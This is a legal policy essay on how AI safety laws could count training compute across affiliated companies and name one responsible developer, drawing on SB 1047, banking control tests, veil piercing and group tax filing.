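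An AI regulator could apply the four-part integrated-enterprise test to Alpha and Beta by replacing labour relations with control over training. But courts don't always accept the test in other fields. In *Papa v. Katy Industries* (1999), a federal appeals court refused to use it to decide whether an employer was too small for discrimination law to apply. The court would count an affiliate's workers only if the grounds for veil piercing existed, if the owner had split the business to avoid the discrimination laws, or if the parent had directed the discriminatory act. There is no standard count of how often the test succeeds, and the result depends heavily on which court or agency applies it.

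Banking law is the most predictable of the four. Under the Bank Holding Company Act, a company controls a bank if it has 25 per cent of any class of voting shares or controls the election of most of the directors. The Federal Reserve can also find control below 25 per cent if the company exercises a controlling influence. Under its 2020 rules, it presumes control if an investor has at least 15 per cent of the votes and business with that investor accounts for at least 2 per cent of the bank's revenue or expenses. This test would easily cover Alpha and Beta. It would also link Gamma to its cloud supplier if the supplier held 30 per cent of the votes, and probably at 15 per cent, since chips are likely to account for far more than 2 per cent of Gamma's expenses.

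The reply shows that the law can treat several companies as one, but existing doctrines are less suited to this task than it suggests. The labour and banking tests work best because an agency or legislature designed them for a particular threshold. Under veil piercing and consolidation, a judge would decide whether to treat the companies as one after something had gone wrong.

The argument that bad faith would be obvious has a similar weakness, because a group that divided its work for ordinary commercial reasons would have shown no bad faith. Adding "together with its affiliates" to the sample text would help more than any of the four doctrines.

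### SB 1047's instruction to disregard corporate form

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) dealt with corporate structure directly. Section 22606(c)(2) told courts to "disregard corporate formalities" and impose joint and several liability on affiliated companies, as far as the law allowed, if two conditions were met:

- the companies had designed their structure to "purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability"
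- the resulting structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties or damages, or an injunction.

Under joint and several liability, the state could have collected the full amount from any one of the companies. The same subsection also voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability to someone else in exchange for access to its products.

Suppose Parent had made Beta the developer and deliberately underfunded it. For a violation that caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30 per cent for a later violation. The model's 1.4 × 10^26 operations would cost about $175 million, so the maximum penalties would be $17.5 million and $52.5 million. Beta, with yearly revenue of $20 million, might be unable to pay either.

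Under ordinary veil piercing, the state would have needed to show that Beta was not really separate from Parent, and a court could still have refused to pierce. The clause would have required the court to act once the state proved the structure's purpose and its effect on recovery. The state could then have collected from Alpha without first tracing liability through Parent.

The liability clause in SB 1047's enforcement section would have applied only after someone had breached a duty, so it would not have decided who was a developer. The bill relied on its definition of a person, which included groups acting in concert, to bring a divided training run within the law. It also left "affiliated" undefined, and a group with a plausible tax or financing reason for its structure could have denied that it acted "purposely and unreasonably".

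SB 53 has no such clause, but one would be worth including in a new law to stop a corporate group from leaving its responsible company without money. A separate rule would have to decide which companies the law covers.

### The case against wide aggregation

Appenzeller and Perault work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and so has an interest in lighter rules for them. They argue that start-ups raise large sums because training is expensive, so a rule that treats spending as a sign of size will burden the firms it was meant to spare. In their example, one developer spends $10 million on fine-tuning a model that another developer spent $40 million pretraining. Adding the two sums could bring the smaller firm under the rule because of money it never had.

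Aggregation by ownership could have a similar effect. Few start-ups can pay for 10^26 operations without a large backer. If the law counted the backer's revenue, a start-up with one big investor would have heavier duties than an identical start-up with twenty small ones. Some large companies might then refuse to invest.

This argument is strong against counting every investor with material influence but weak against adding Alpha's computing to Beta's. Appenzeller and Perault recommend revenue thresholds instead, but the law would still have to specify whose revenue counts. A revenue test also misses laboratories with ample funding but no sales. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion in its first year without selling a product.

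The second drawback is uncertainty. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock et al., 2024) explains that an unclear definition leads some companies to comply when they don't need to and others to break the law by accident. It also produces more litigation and less protection for the public. Wide aggregation makes this worse because a company's status can depend on facts that another company keeps secret. North can measure its own 0.6 × 10^26 operations but not South's. A test based on working relationships, like section 414(m) in tax law, would cover more contractors but leave more of them unsure of their status.

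A legislature could reduce the uncertainty by putting the main definition in the statute and letting an agency add detail. Bullock and colleagues note that agencies can usually update definitions faster than legislatures, but that companies have more grounds to challenge an agency's definition in court. The statute should therefore expressly authorise the agency to define control and acting in concert, rather than leave it to rely on a general rulemaking power.

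A wide rule can also give duties to companies that cannot perform them. Gamma's cloud supplier could report that it had rented out chips, but without access to the weights it could not assess whether the model would help someone build a weapon. If the supplier had to publish a safety framework, it would have to base it on whatever Gamma told it. SB 1047 avoided this mistake by giving compute providers duties of their own, such as checking customers' identities.

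Even those narrower duties on compute providers proved hard to pass. According to CSIS, SB 1047 was the only one of six state bills it compared that covered compute providers, and EU legislators never considered such an obligation. But Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is weak evidence against covering more companies, because he objected that the bill concentrated on the largest and most expensive models and could overlook dangerous smaller ones.

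### Naming one responsible company

Most of these objections concern giving duties to every member of a group. They are much weaker against a rule that counts every member's computing but makes one company responsible for the duties. American tax law takes a similar approach when a corporate group files a single return. The parent company normally deals with the tax authorities for the whole group, though each member remains liable for all of the group's tax.

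An AI law should let the group choose the responsible company only from members that have access to the training records, authority to delay the release and enough money to correct a problem. A holding company with no engineers could qualify if it had a contractual right to the records and could give the laboratories binding orders. The group should name the company before training begins, or as soon as it expects to pass the threshold, so that someone is responsible during the run as well as after it.

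A legislature could combine the best parts of the five rules as follows:

1. Compare the threshold with all the computing that went into the model, whoever supplied it.
2. Cover the persons who could change or stop the training or decide on the release, together with companies under at least 50 per cent common control that worked on the model.
3. Cover someone who modifies an unrelated company's published model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computing.
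4. Require the covered companies to name one responsible member, and require everyone who did part of the training to give that member the relevant records and warnings.
5. If they name nobody, make the company that ordered the training responsible until release, and the company that releases the model responsible after that.
6. Let the state collect penalties from a controlling owner if the responsible company can't pay.

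If a law counts all the computing used to train a model, as Illinois appears to do, no one has to decide which company "used" each operation. North and South would have to keep records and pass on warnings but would not have to write a safety framework. Beta would be covered even if it came up with the second stage on its own, because it controlled that stage and the release, and Alpha's computing would count toward the model's total.

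The second item would still cause disputes. Gamma's cloud supplier can veto the laboratory's budget, and any supplier can cut off a customer that doesn't pay. The statute should specify that a general financial veto or a right to end a service for non-payment is not power over training. But if the cloud supplier had used its veto to make Gamma train a larger model, it would have helped decide the run's design and should be covered. A regulator would need Gamma's internal records to discover this, so the law should let the regulator request them before deciding which companies are developers.
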